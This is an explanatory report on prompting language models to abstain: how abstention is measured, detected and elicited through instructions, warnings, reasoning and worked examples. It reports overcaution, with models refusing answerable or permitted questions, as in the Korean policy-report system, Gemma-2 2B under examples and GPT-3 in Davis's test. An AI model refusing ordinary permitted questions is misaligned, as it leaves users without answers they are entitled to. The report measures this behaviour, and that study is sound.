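# Prompting language models to abstain: how well it works across task types and model sizes

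## What does it mean for a language model to abstain, and how is it measured?

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. In a chatbot, the prompt includes the user's question and the earlier turns of the conversation. The operator, meaning the company or developer that runs the service, usually adds instructions before the question. Changing the prompt changes the text that the model continues, but not the model itself, which was set by its training.

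This procedure does not guarantee a true reply, and a model can produce a fluent one whether or not its training data contained the answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) gives two examples from tests with invented names. When asked what Busu Bobaka does for a living, Mistral Small 3 replied that Busu Bobaka is a YouTuber. When asked who Emily Brown's father is, Gemma 7B replied that it had no information and could not answer.

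Gemma's reply is an abstention, which *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines as the refusal to answer a query. A model can abstain by writing "I don't know", by choosing an option such as "Unknown" from a list, or by pointing out that the question has no answer. Prompting for abstention means wording the prompt so that the model abstains when it should. The prompt may give permission to decline, show examples of declining, or state the penalty for a wrong answer.

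### Reasons to abstain

Questions with no determinable answer are called unanswerable questions. Some leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of tests for abstention, gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned, so medical knowledge alone cannot determine it. Other questions rest on a false premise (how fast do leopards with wings fly?) or ask for something that nobody knows. Others are ambiguous, such as "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", an example from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026). More than one film has that title, and adding "2006" makes the question answerable.

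In other cases the question is sound but the model doesn't know the answer, because the fact is obscure or newer than the training data. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about elections held in 2023, after its models' training data ended. Gaps in knowledge differ between models, unlike details missing from the question itself, such as the dog's weight. A model that has learned more has fewer reasons to abstain, so a low number of abstentions can mean either that the model knows the answers or that it guesses when it doesn't.

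The two cases can overlap. Itai and colleagues ask who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, which does not exist, and classify the question under limits of the model's knowledge, but it could also be classified as a question with a false premise.

A model may also have to abstain because somebody has ruled the subject out. Wen and colleagues group such cases under human values, including requests that threaten safety or privacy and requests for the model's personal opinions. An operator can also ban harmless subjects. In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) told models to refuse every question about a subject such as rivers and to reply only "Abstained". They chose harmless subjects so that the models' existing safety training would not affect the results. To obey such a ban, a model only has to recognize the topic. It doesn't have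 to judge whether an answer exists or whether it knows the answer, which is the hard part of the other cases. This report focuses on unanswerable questions and gaps in knowledge, and covers bans only where an experiment on them bears on prompting or measurement in general.

### Tasks and models

In a fixed-answer task, such as classification, true/false or multiple choice, the model picks its answer from a given list. It can abstain within the rules only if the list includes an abstention option. For example, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote multiple-choice questions about Arctic research with one right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version of each question, they replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Only abstaining earns credit in that version, although the question still has an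 answer in the research literature. Whether a fixed-answer question counts as unanswerable can therefore depend on the list alone.

In an open-ended task, the model writes its answer in its own words, so it can abstain without a special option. It can phrase an abstention in many ways, which makes abstentions harder to recognise.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1, which appears in many of the experiments, comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Developers of closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o usually don't publish the number, so outsiders know only which model in a product family is larger.

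Training matters as well as size. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may follow a question with an answer, more questions or whatever else tends to come after such a line on the web. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on examples of instructions and good replies, and often then on human preferences between replies. The difference matters for prompting because "say so if you don't know" is an instruction, and a base model has not been trained to follow instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues tested both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1.

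### Five outcomes and what people compute from them

Wen and colleagues sort replies into a table with six cells. The rows show whether the model should have answered or abstained, based on labels people gave the questions beforehand, and the columns show what the model did. One cell is always empty because an unanswerable question has no correct answer. The numbers below are from an invented test with 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions.

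| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable (60) | N₁ = 45 | N₂ = 10 | N₃ = 5 |
| Unanswerable (40) | – | N₄ = 20 | N₅ = 20 |

Most of the measures in the literature are ratios of these cells.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate: share of all questions on which the model abstains | (N₃ + N₅) / all | 25 / 100 = 25% |
| Coverage: share of all questions that get an answer | (N₁ + N₂ + N₄) / all | 75 / 100 = 75% |
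| Abstention precision: share of abstentions that are appropriate | N₅ / (N₃ + N₅) | 20 / 25 = 80% |
| Accuracy when answering | N₁ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₄) | 45 / 75 = 60% |
| Over-abstention rate: share of answerable questions on which the model abstains | N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃) | 5 / 60 = 8.3% |

Strictly, an abstention is over-abstention only if the model could have answered correctly. Few tests check this, and the formula in the table counts all five abstentions on answerable questions as over-abstention, including any where the model would have been wrong.

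None of these numbers is enough on its own to judge a model. A model that abstains on everything never gives a wrong answer and correctly abstains on all 40 unanswerable questions, but its coverage is zero and its over-abstention rate is 100%. A model that never abstains has full coverage and no over-abstention, but it answers all 40 unanswerable questions. Ordinary accuracy on the 60 answerable questions, 75% in the example, rewards never abstaining, because an abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, and a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

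The abstention rate measures how readily a model abstains, not how well it judges when to. Wilcox and colleagues ran eight recent models from the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT families on their Arctic questions, with and without the right answer among the options. When the right answer was listed, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0.0% to 63.0%. Removing it raised the rate by only about five percentage points on average. Most of the difference between models therefore had little to do with whether a right answer was available.

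Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the model from the example is asked 1,000 questions, of which only 100 are unanswerable, and abstains at the same rates as before, on 8.3% of the answerable questions (75 of 900) and half of the unanswerable ones (50 of 100). Its precision is now 50 out of 125, or 40%, half of what it was. Many test collections contain a far larger share of unanswerable questions than everyday use probably does, so high precision on them is a poor guide to how annoying the model would be in practice.

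Wen and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together. A comparison of systems that answer questions from Korean policy reports, by Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *MARO*, shows why. One simple system, strictly instructed to refuse when the evidence was missing, refused all 10 unanswerable questions. It also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. In about half of those needless refusals, it had retrieved at least one of the passages containing the evidence.

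### Recall has more than one definition

Abstention recall measures how often a model abstains when it should, but papers compute it in inconsistent ways.

Kirichenko and colleagues calculate recall using only the questions labeled as ones where the model should abstain. In the example, there are 40 of these and the model abstains on 20, so recall is N₅ / (N₄ + N₅) = 50%. Wen and colleagues describe recall in almost the same words, as the proportion of cases where models abstain when they should, but their formula is N₅ / (N₂ + N₄ + N₅). It adds the 10 wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator, which gives 20 / 50 = 40%. The reasoning is that a model should abstain when it would otherwise answer wrongly, so each wrong answer counts as a missed abstention, even if the question is labeled answerable.

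That idea comes from work such as Feng and colleagues', which the survey cites for the formula. In their main tests, they first have the model answer every question, then treat the ones it gets wrong as those it should have abstained on, instead of using fixed labels. An abstention is appropriate if it prevented a wrong answer rather than suppressing a right one. Applying this to the example requires knowing how the model would have answered the five answerable questions on which it abstained. If it would have got three right and two wrong, 22 of its 25 abstentions were appropriate, so precision rises to 88% and recall is 22 out of 52, or 42%.

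The survey's version is a hybrid of the two approaches. It counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed abstention, but doesn't count an abstention that prevented such an answer as a correct one. Suppose a better-informed model corrects the 10 wrong answers and abstains on exactly the same questions as before. Its recall on the unanswerable questions stays at 50%, but its recall by the survey's formula rises from 40% to 50%, so it seems better at abstaining even though only its answers have improved. Since larger models generally make fewer mistakes, the formula can make them appear better at abstaining even when they aren't.

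Two papers that report "abstention recall" may therefore not be comparable, so readers have to check the denominator. Wilcox and colleagues use the survey's formula and warn that it differs from recall on the unanswerable items alone. Other papers define the terms differently. In *Twin Worlds* (2026), "recall" is the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly, which in the example is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Itai and colleagues use "abstention rate" for the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, so they would report 50% where the survey reports 25%. *Abstain-R1* (2026) avoids most of this ambiguity by reporting separate rates for refusals on unanswerable questions (50%) and false "I don't know" responses on answerable ones (8.3%). Neither rate changes when the mix of questions changes or when the model's wrong answers become right ones, which makes this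 pair the safest basis for comparing models. Below, "abstention recall" is used as Kirichenko and colleagues define it, which gives 50% in the example.

### Recognising an abstention

All these measures require sorting the replies into answers and abstentions. In a fixed-answer task, a program reads off the chosen option. Free-text replies need an abstention detector, and there are two common kinds.

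The cheaper method, phrase matching, searches replies for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". Vasisht and colleagues compared it with human labels on 934 replies and found it right on 92.3% of them. Its typical mistake was counting a reply as an abstention when it opened with a refusal but then supplied the information. They added a rule that counts a reply as an answer if more than 100 words follow the refusal and a word like "however" after it introduces an offer rather than another refusal. Accuracy rose to 93.8%, about the same as GPT-4o achieved on the same replies. These conditions were favourable, though, because the models in the prompting experiments were told to write one particular word, and under the plain instruction Llama 3.1 wrote exactly that word 93% of the time.

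The other kind of detector is a second language model, the judge, which is given the question, the reply and a description of what counts as an abstention, and decides whether the reply is one. A judge can recognise "Leopards don't have wings" as an abstention, which a phrase list would miss. Kirichenko and colleagues used the small Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and checked it against human annotators. It agreed with them on 88% of replies but missed 17% of the abstentions they had marked. GPT-4o was hardly more accurate overall, at 89%, and missed more abstentions, 23%, but raised fewer false alarms. The judge's prompt also includes a label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. If the judge relies on the label in doubtful cases, it would make models look better at abstaining than they are.

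How often a judge errs depends mostly on how clearly the replies answer or decline. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, where the replies were short and either named a fact or declined to, the judge matched the human labels on all 200 examples. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports 95% agreement on 100 replies that were more varied. Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on between 89.7% and 95.3% of replies. They disagreed mostly about partial answers, in which the model asked for clarification, or admitted a limitation and then helped a little.

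The definition of abstention matters most for such mixed replies. Khoeurn and colleagues asked for the 2024 budget of an on-demand bus service in the city of Cheongju, a figure that their reports did not contain. Their more elaborate system replied that the material did not state the figure, but then gave general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020. They call this a hedge and count hedges separately. In their first run, the system hedged on nine of the ten unanswerable questions and answered the tenth. Its recall is therefore 90% if hedges count as abstentions and zero if they count as answers. Automatic detectors had trouble with this material. A judge agreed with human verdicts on only 45 of 80 cases, and a set of hand-written rules agreed on 67.

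Benchmarks differ on whether a hedged answer counts as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, and their judge counts an approximate answer with a disclaimer about outdated knowledge. Itai and colleagues reuse that judge's instructions, and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) adopts nearly the same text. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests robots that answer questions about their surroundings, uses a narrower definition. It treats "Most likely red" as an answer, and does the same for one reasonable interpretation with a disclaimer attached. A model with a cautious style will score far higher under the broad definition than under the narrow one. A difference of only a few points in recall between two models may be because one phrases its doubts in a way that the judge more readily counts as abstention.

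## Which instructions make a model abstain, and what does each wording add?

People have been writing instructions to abstain since OpenAI released GPT-3, a base model, in 2020. GPT-3 answered simple factual questions well, but it also answered absurd ones. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* includes an exchange in which Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has, and it answered "one".

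OpenAI's sample prompt for question answering began by describing a "highly intelligent question answering bot" that would respond "Unknown" to nonsense, trickery and questions with no clear answer. It then gave sample questions and answers, including "What is the square root of banana?" with the reply "Unknown". This format suits a base model because the most likely continuation of the prompt is the reply such a bot would give.

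In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used a version of this prompt to test GPT-3 on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. Their version had no introduction, and the reply to the banana question was "I have no comment". They also wrote a "helpful" prompt in which a Professor Smith is explicitly told to reply "I have no comment" unless "completely certain of the answer". With this prompt, the share of true replies from the largest GPT-3 rose from 20.4% to 58.1%.

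However, Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" as true, because it asserts nothing false. The share of replies that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, and GPT-3 with no prompt reached 23.4%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from true replies that gave little or no information.

A small experiment by Davis (2022) shows how hard it can be to judge such abstentions. A blog post, *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense*, had proposed a prompt that made GPT-3 reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions. Davis added "I don't know" as a reply for meaningful questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer. GPT-3 then gave that reply to some very easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When Davis ran some of the questions with the original prompt, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to those it had abstained on, so what looked like over-abstention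 hadn't replaced any right answers there.

### Permission

The mildest instruction allows the model to abstain but leaves answering as the default. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the line "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'" on 500 short factual questions, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the models abstained on 4% of the questions without any instruction and 55% with this line. The 55% rate isn't clearly excessive, since models forced to answer were right only 35% to 61% of the time on the full set of 1,000 questions.

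The effect differs greatly between models. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked three models questions from PopQA, which covers many obscure facts, and told them to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% of the questions to 29%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 22%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 44% to 33%. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%, which makes the instruction useless for that model. Every question in the set has an answer, so the models differ here in how they handle gaps in their own knowledge.

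Permission to abstain may work partly by giving the model a reply to use. Moon also tried prompts that asked for abstention when confidence was below 75%. Prompts that didn't supply a reply produced abstention rates between 9% and 20%, while those that mentioned "I don't know" or "I abstain" produced 24% to 91%. The wordings differed in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. But a model told only to "abstain" has to work out how to phrase an abstention, and a prompt can easily supply the phrase.

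### Conditions

A condition makes abstention the default, so the model should answer only if some test is met. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses "Answer only if you are certain, else choose I Don't Know" for medical multiple-choice questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) instructs the model to answer "I don't know" if "uncertain". This wording lies between permission and a condition because answering remains the default, but the model should abstain when its answer is doubtful as well as when it is unknown.

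Some conditions concern the question instead of the model's confidence. Under "Answer only if the question is answerable", the model has to check for a missing detail or a false premise, which it may be able to detect even in an unfamiliar subject. A condition based only on certainty may not stop the model from answering a question with a false premise, because it can be quite confident in that answer.

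Stricter wording doesn't reliably make models abstain more. Moon's models abstained on 10% of questions when told "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", compared with 55% when simply told they could abstain. A wording that works on one model also may not work on another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B until the researchers reworded it.

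### Warnings about harm

A prompt can also warn the model that mistakes are dangerous. Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025) tested two such warnings in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, using their own dataset, Abstain-QA. Of its 2,900 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 1,000 from PopQA. The other 900 are new and cover the ragas, or scales, of Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. The researchers chose this topic because they expected training data to cover it poorly.

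Each question has five options, one of which is "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half the questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, so only that option is correct. A model can choose it either because it can't work out the answer or because it has worked it out and found it missing from the list.

The researchers varied how strongly the prompt urged abstention:

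- The standard prompt lists the option without urging the model to use it. Some of the Carnatic prompts add a note that the option is available.
- The abstain clause warns that a wrong answer "can have extreme negative impacts". It tells the model to choose the option at "the slightest suspicion" that it doesn't know, or if the right answer seems to be missing.
- The extreme abstain clause adds emotional pressure. The writer "will be imprisoned and fined" if the model makes mistakes, and begs it to answer only when "super confident".

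They combined each of these with three task prompts. The base prompt asks for an option number and forbids explanation. The verbal-confidence prompt also asks for a confidence score from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any score of 3 or less as an abstention. The chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before choosing. They tested three OpenAI models and three open Mistral models, all now old.

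The table below gives results for three of them on the Carnatic questions with the base prompt. Madhusudhan and colleagues report abstention rates for unanswerable questions and for all questions. Half of the questions are answerable, so the rate for those is twice the overall rate minus the rate for unanswerable questions.

| Model and clause | Abstention on unanswerable questions (recall) | Abstention on answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
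|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, standard | 32.8% | 7.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, abstain | 50.8% | 17.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, extreme | 62.2% | 30.8% | 38.4% |
| Mistral 7B, standard | 3.5% | 1.3% | 25.7% |
| Mistral 7B, abstain | 35.5% | 26.5% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B, extreme | 45.1% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, standard | 0.6% | 0.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, abstain | 10.2% | 2.0% | 24.6% |
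| GPT-3.5 Turbo, extreme | 7.1% | 1.3% | 26.6% |

With the warnings, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B abstained far more on unanswerable questions, but each lost about ten percentage points of accuracy on answerable ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, moving from the abstain clause to the extreme clause raised abstention by 11.4 points on unanswerable questions and 13.6 points on answerable ones, so the stronger wording increased unwanted abstention more than wanted abstention. Both warnings had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

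On the MMLU questions, the milder clause was often more effective. It raised Mistral 7B's recall from 18.6% to 71.4%, while the extreme clause raised it only to 30.0%. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that the extreme clause is too complex for weaker models. The wording may also matter, because the milder clause calls for abstention at "the slightest suspicion", whereas the extreme clause calls for it when the model is "unsure", which arguably takes more doubt. The clauses also differ in more than strength, since the extreme clause in the base prompt says that the model may need to reason step by step but isn't allowed to.

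### Readiness and judgement

Suppose that a model abstains when its doubt about a question exceeds a cut-off. An instruction could make the model readier to abstain by lowering the cut-off, which would increase abstention on answerable and unanswerable questions alike. Or it could improve the model's judgement of when to abstain, so that its doubt is high mainly on questions where it should abstain.

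A higher recall can come from either. Subtracting the abstention rate on answerable questions doesn't tell them apart, because the difference can grow or shrink when only the cut-off moves. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a better measure:

d′ = z(abstention rate on unanswerable questions) − z(abstention rate on answerable questions)

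Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If a model abstains equally often on both kinds of question, d′ is zero. An instruction that moves only the cut-off leaves d′ unchanged, provided doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of question.

Neither clause raises d′ for GPT-4 Turbo or Mistral 7B in the table. For GPT-4 Turbo, d′ is 0.97 with the standard prompt, 0.97 with the abstain clause and 0.81 with the extreme clause. The abstain clause raised its recall by 18 points without any sign of better judgement, and the extreme clause may have made its judgement slightly worse. For Mistral 7B, the values are 0.41, 0.26 and 0.28, although the first is based on only about 22 abstentions.

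The subject of the questions made a much bigger difference. With the same abstain clause, GPT-3.5 Turbo's d′ was about 0.8 on Carnatic music but 2.1 on PopQA, meaning that on PopQA the model was better at detecting whether the right answer was on the list. It abstained on 66.4% of the unanswerable PopQA questions and only 5.0% of the answerable ones.

These figures depend on the labels "answerable" and "unanswerable", which don't reflect what the model knows. Random guessing among the four substantive options would be right on 25% of the answerable Carnatic questions. Mistral 7B scored 25.7% on them with the standard prompt, so it was probably guessing on most of them. A model that knew so little but had good judgement would have abstained on nearly all of them. Much of the accuracy that Mistral 7B lost under the warnings therefore came from lucky guesses.

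Zong and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for a best guess after every abstention, which lets them compare abstention rates on questions the model would have got wrong and questions it would have got right. Under the permission instruction, GPT-5 mini abstained on 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also on 53% of those it would have got right. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 47% and 16%. The differences are 35 and 31 points, so the two models separated wrong answers from right ones about equally well, even though GPT-5 mini abstained far more often. However, a forced guess may not be exactly what the model would have answered without the option to abstain.

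Two methods can also be compared when they answer about the same number of questions. Zong and colleagues had Gemini state its confidence in each answer and kept only the answers with the highest scores. With 70.6% of the questions answered, 33.0% of the answers were wrong. When Gemini was only given permission to abstain, it answered 70.4% of the questions, and 32.5% of those answers were wrong. Letting Gemini choose when to abstain therefore worked about as well as sorting its answers by stated confidence.

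### Asking the model to reason or state its confidence first

Abstain-QA reports mixed results for chain of thought, which could improve judgement by letting the model notice a problem before it answers. With the standard clause, chain of thought made GPT-4 Turbo much readier to abstain on the Carnatic questions but did not improve its judgement. Recall rose from 32.8% to 67.1%, a larger increase than either warning produced with the base prompt, but abstention on answerable questions also rose, from 7.8% to 39.9%, and d′ fell from 0.97 to 0.70.

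Chain-of-thought reasoning was more useful on MMLU. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's recall from 26.0% to 39.4% and its accuracy on answerable questions from 77.0% to 80.8%. Adding the abstain clause to chain of thought raised recall further, to 59.0%, with accuracy at 79.2%. These results are consistent with reasoning helping the model answer the questions. A model that has worked out the answer to a maths problem can check whether it is among the options. Reasoning helps less when the model lacks the facts, as it often did with Carnatic music.

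Newer models gained much less from being asked to reason step by step. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-VL 32B on questions about images and long documents. They made about half of the questions unanswerable, for example by hiding the page with the evidence. On the document questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's recall from 17.0% to 15.7% and GPT-5's from 2.0% to 0.6%. One possible reason is that the standard prompt allowed abstention without drawing attention to it, whereas Abstain-QA always listed abstention among the options.

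What the model was asked to reason about made a large difference. Asking Claude to reason, before answering, about whether the evidence was available raised its recall on the image questions from 1.2% under the standard prompt to 62.8%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly, from 60.7% to 64.3%. On the document questions, recall reached 82.8%, but accuracy fell from 67.3% to 46.4%.

The extreme abstain clause also worked better on these models than on the older ones. On the document questions, it raised recall from 17.0% to 71.2% for Claude and from 2.0% to 53.5% for GPT-5, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than three points for each. Claude abstained on about 9% of the answerable questions and GPT-5 on about 7%. The researchers conclude that the models already had signs of uncertainty under the standard prompt but didn't act on them. Even with the clause, both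 models answered many questions they should have abstained on, especially about images, where Claude's recall was 41.7%.

The effect of asking for a confidence score also differs between model generations. In Abstain-QA, it helped inconsistently. With the standard clause, GPT-4 Turbo's recall on the Carnatic questions was 33.3% with confidence scores and 32.8% without. For GPT-5 on the document questions, counting scores of 3 or less as abstentions raised recall from 2.0% to 58.6%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 62.9% to 61.7%. That is slightly better than the result with the extreme clause, and it required no threats. Qwen 2.5-VL's recall rose much less, from 3.6% to 13.6%.

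These results call for some caution because the researchers chose the cut-off of 3 after trying four values on the test questions. Much of the abstaining also happens outside the model, which supplies a score while whoever runs the test decides which scores are too low. An operator can therefore adjust the cut-off without rewriting the prompt, but a user who sees only the model's reply would still see an answer with a low score attached.

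### Wordings that backfire

Some additions to a prompt reduce abstention by accident. Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before questions in a prompt that asked for abstention below 75% confidence, and the abstention rate fell from 20% to 9%. Without this line, many of the abstentions came after the first sentence of the reply, so a short reply may leave little room for them. The effect was even greater on a version of the open model OLMo 3 7B that Moon had trained to abstain, which answered 1% of the questions without the line and over 90% with it. An operator who asks for short replies to save money or screen space could undo an abstention instruction elsewhere in the prompt.

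Combining instructions can also make judgement worse. In Abstain-QA, GPT-3.5 Turbo was given both a request for confidence scores and the abstain clause, and it abstained on 39.1% of the unanswerable Carnatic questions and about 46.5% of the answerable ones, which is worse than abstaining at random. On MMLU with the base prompt, the extreme clause lowered the model's recall from 2.4% to 1.6%. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), a prompt with negative examples increased both the correct and the incorrect abstentions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

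Earlier turns of a conversation can matter as much as the instruction. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models that answer from search results and varied what came before the reply. With neutral evidence, a confident earlier answer from the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points. A user who insisted on a claim raised the rate by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed it for Gemma. That user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and replies that it couldn't confirm it counted as abstentions. The request may therefore explain the increase as much as the pressure does.

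## Can examples in the prompt teach a model when to abstain?

Worked examples demonstrate the behaviour that an instruction describes. The operator writes a few questions and follows each with a reply, using answers for some and abstentions for others. The new question goes at the end, followed by a cue such as "A:", and the model continues the text from there. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call the effect in-context learning because the model picks up a behaviour from the examples while its parameters stay the same.

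Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, wrote a prompt of this kind with three answered and three declined questions. One answered question is about the highest building in New York, and the reply is One World Trade Center. One declined question is about how many 20-seat buses a class of 39 students and "several teachers" needs for a trip. The reply is that this depends on the number of teachers, and it ends "Thus, the answer is unknown."

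A model could take three things from such examples:

- The form of an abstention. The examples contain the phrase "the answer is unknown", which makes that phrase a likely continuation.
- The frequency of abstention. Half of the replies decline, so the model may decline more often, whatever the question.
- The criterion for abstaining. The declined questions lack something that the answered ones have, such as the number of teachers.

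Only the criterion improves the model's judgement. The form and the frequency affect only its readiness to abstain.

Researchers can test separately whether a model picks up the form, the frequency or the criterion of abstention from the examples. To test the form, they can put the abstention phrase in an instruction, leave out the examples and see how much of the effect remains. To test the frequency, they can keep the number and order of the examples fixed and change only the share with abstentions as replies, say from one in six to five in six. If the model copies the frequency, it will abstain more on answerable and unanswerable questions alike, and d′, the measure of judgement introduced above, will stay the same. To test the criterion, they can swap the replies in the examples, so that answerable questions get abstentions and unanswerable ones get answers. The swap should badly impair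 the judgement of a model that relies on the criterion and make little difference to one that copies only the form and the frequency.

The form of the examples may matter a lot. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) summarise earlier work by Min and colleagues, who found that on other tasks examples work largely by showing the model the possible replies, the kind of input and the format, rather than which reply goes with which input. Experiments on abstention have so far run only parts of Min and colleagues' tests.

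### Declining a named topic

Vasisht and colleagues took their bans on harmless subjects from SELECT, their benchmark for comparing ways of making a model abstain. SELECT contains 394 topics from YAGO, a database that sorts things into categories and subcategories. This let them test whether the model abstains on a banned topic and its subtopics but still answers questions about parent and neighbouring topics. If rivers are banned, for example, the model should abstain on questions about the Nile but still answer questions about oceans or about bodies of water in general. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and each topic has 30 for testing.

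The study compared two prompts. The first contains only the ban on a topic and an instruction to answer everything else normally. The second adds six examples: one about the banned topic, two about subtopics and three about parent or neighbouring topics. Each example includes a stock line of reasoning saying whether the question relates to the banned topic and what to do as a result. The second prompt also asks the model to write out its own reasoning before it replies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of reasoning.

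The first figure in each table cell is for the instruction alone, and the second is for the instruction with reasoned examples. The last column gives d′, calculated from the abstention rates on the banned topic and on the permitted questions, and is approximate because those rates are averages over many topics.

| Model | Abstains on banned topic | Abstains on subtopics | Answers permitted questions | d′ |
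|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 25.2% → 99.4% | 6.0% → 97.6% | 97.9% → 23.3% | 1.4 → 1.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 90.1% → 96.3% | 50.2% → 64.9% | 91.6% → 81.3% | 2.7 → 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.4% → 97.0% | 72.6% → 83.8% | 78.5% → 68.6% | 2.7 → 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.4% → 76.1% | 87.6% → 41.3% | 49.2% → 94.9% | 1.9 → 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.4% → 95.6% | 20.3% → 71.4% | 95.9% → 86.9% | 1.4 → 2.8 |
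| GPT-4o | 97.9% → 99.7% | 69.2% → 79.6% | 95.3% → 94.6% | 3.7 → 4.4 |

Gemma-2 2B mostly ignored the instruction to refuse certain questions until examples were added to the prompt. It then refused nearly everything, including 77% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Half of the examples showed a question being answered, so the model wasn't copying their refusal rate. It seems to have learned how to phrase a refusal but little about when to refuse.

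The examples had the opposite effect on Mistral 7B. With the instruction alone, it refused about half of the permitted questions. With the examples, it answered nearly all of them, but it also answered about a quarter of the questions on the banned topic and more than half of those on subtopics. Examples can therefore make a model either more or less likely to abstain. Mistral may have refused less because the three answered examples clarified the limits of the ban, which the instruction alone had left unclear.

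GPT-3.5 Turbo's abstention rate on the banned topic rose by 58 points, while the share of permitted questions it answered fell by only 9 points. Its d′ doubled, so the examples, the reasoning or both helped it apply the ban to the right questions. There is no sign that either helped Gemma-2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B do this.

Vasisht and colleagues also tested methods that change more than the prompt. One method, activation steering, alters the numbers that pass through a model's layers while it runs. For each topic, they found a pattern in those numbers that distinguishes questions about it from other questions. When a new question matched the pattern, they added a second pattern associated with refusing. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 1,920 sample replies. In a variant, they then trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. These methods need access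 to the model's parameters, so the averages below cover only the four open models.

| Method | Abstains on banned topic | Abstains on subtopics | Answers permitted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 78% | 54% | 79% |
| Instruction with reasoned examples | 92% | 72% | 67% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on replies | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning on replies, then on pairs | 63% | 46% | 85% |

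No method is best in every column. The prompt with examples has the highest average abstention on the banned topic, but Gemma-2 2B and Mistral 7B show opposite results. Models answer the most permitted questions with steering.

Under every method, models abstain less often on subtopics than on the banned topic itself. The abstention rate drops by only about 7 points with fine-tuning on replies, compared with 20 or more with prompting and steering. Fine-tuning may do better partly because its data drew on 20 questions about subtopics, while the prompt contained only two. For Llama 3.1, abstention under prompting and steering fell by a further 20% to 60% between subtopics one level below the banned topic and those five levels below.

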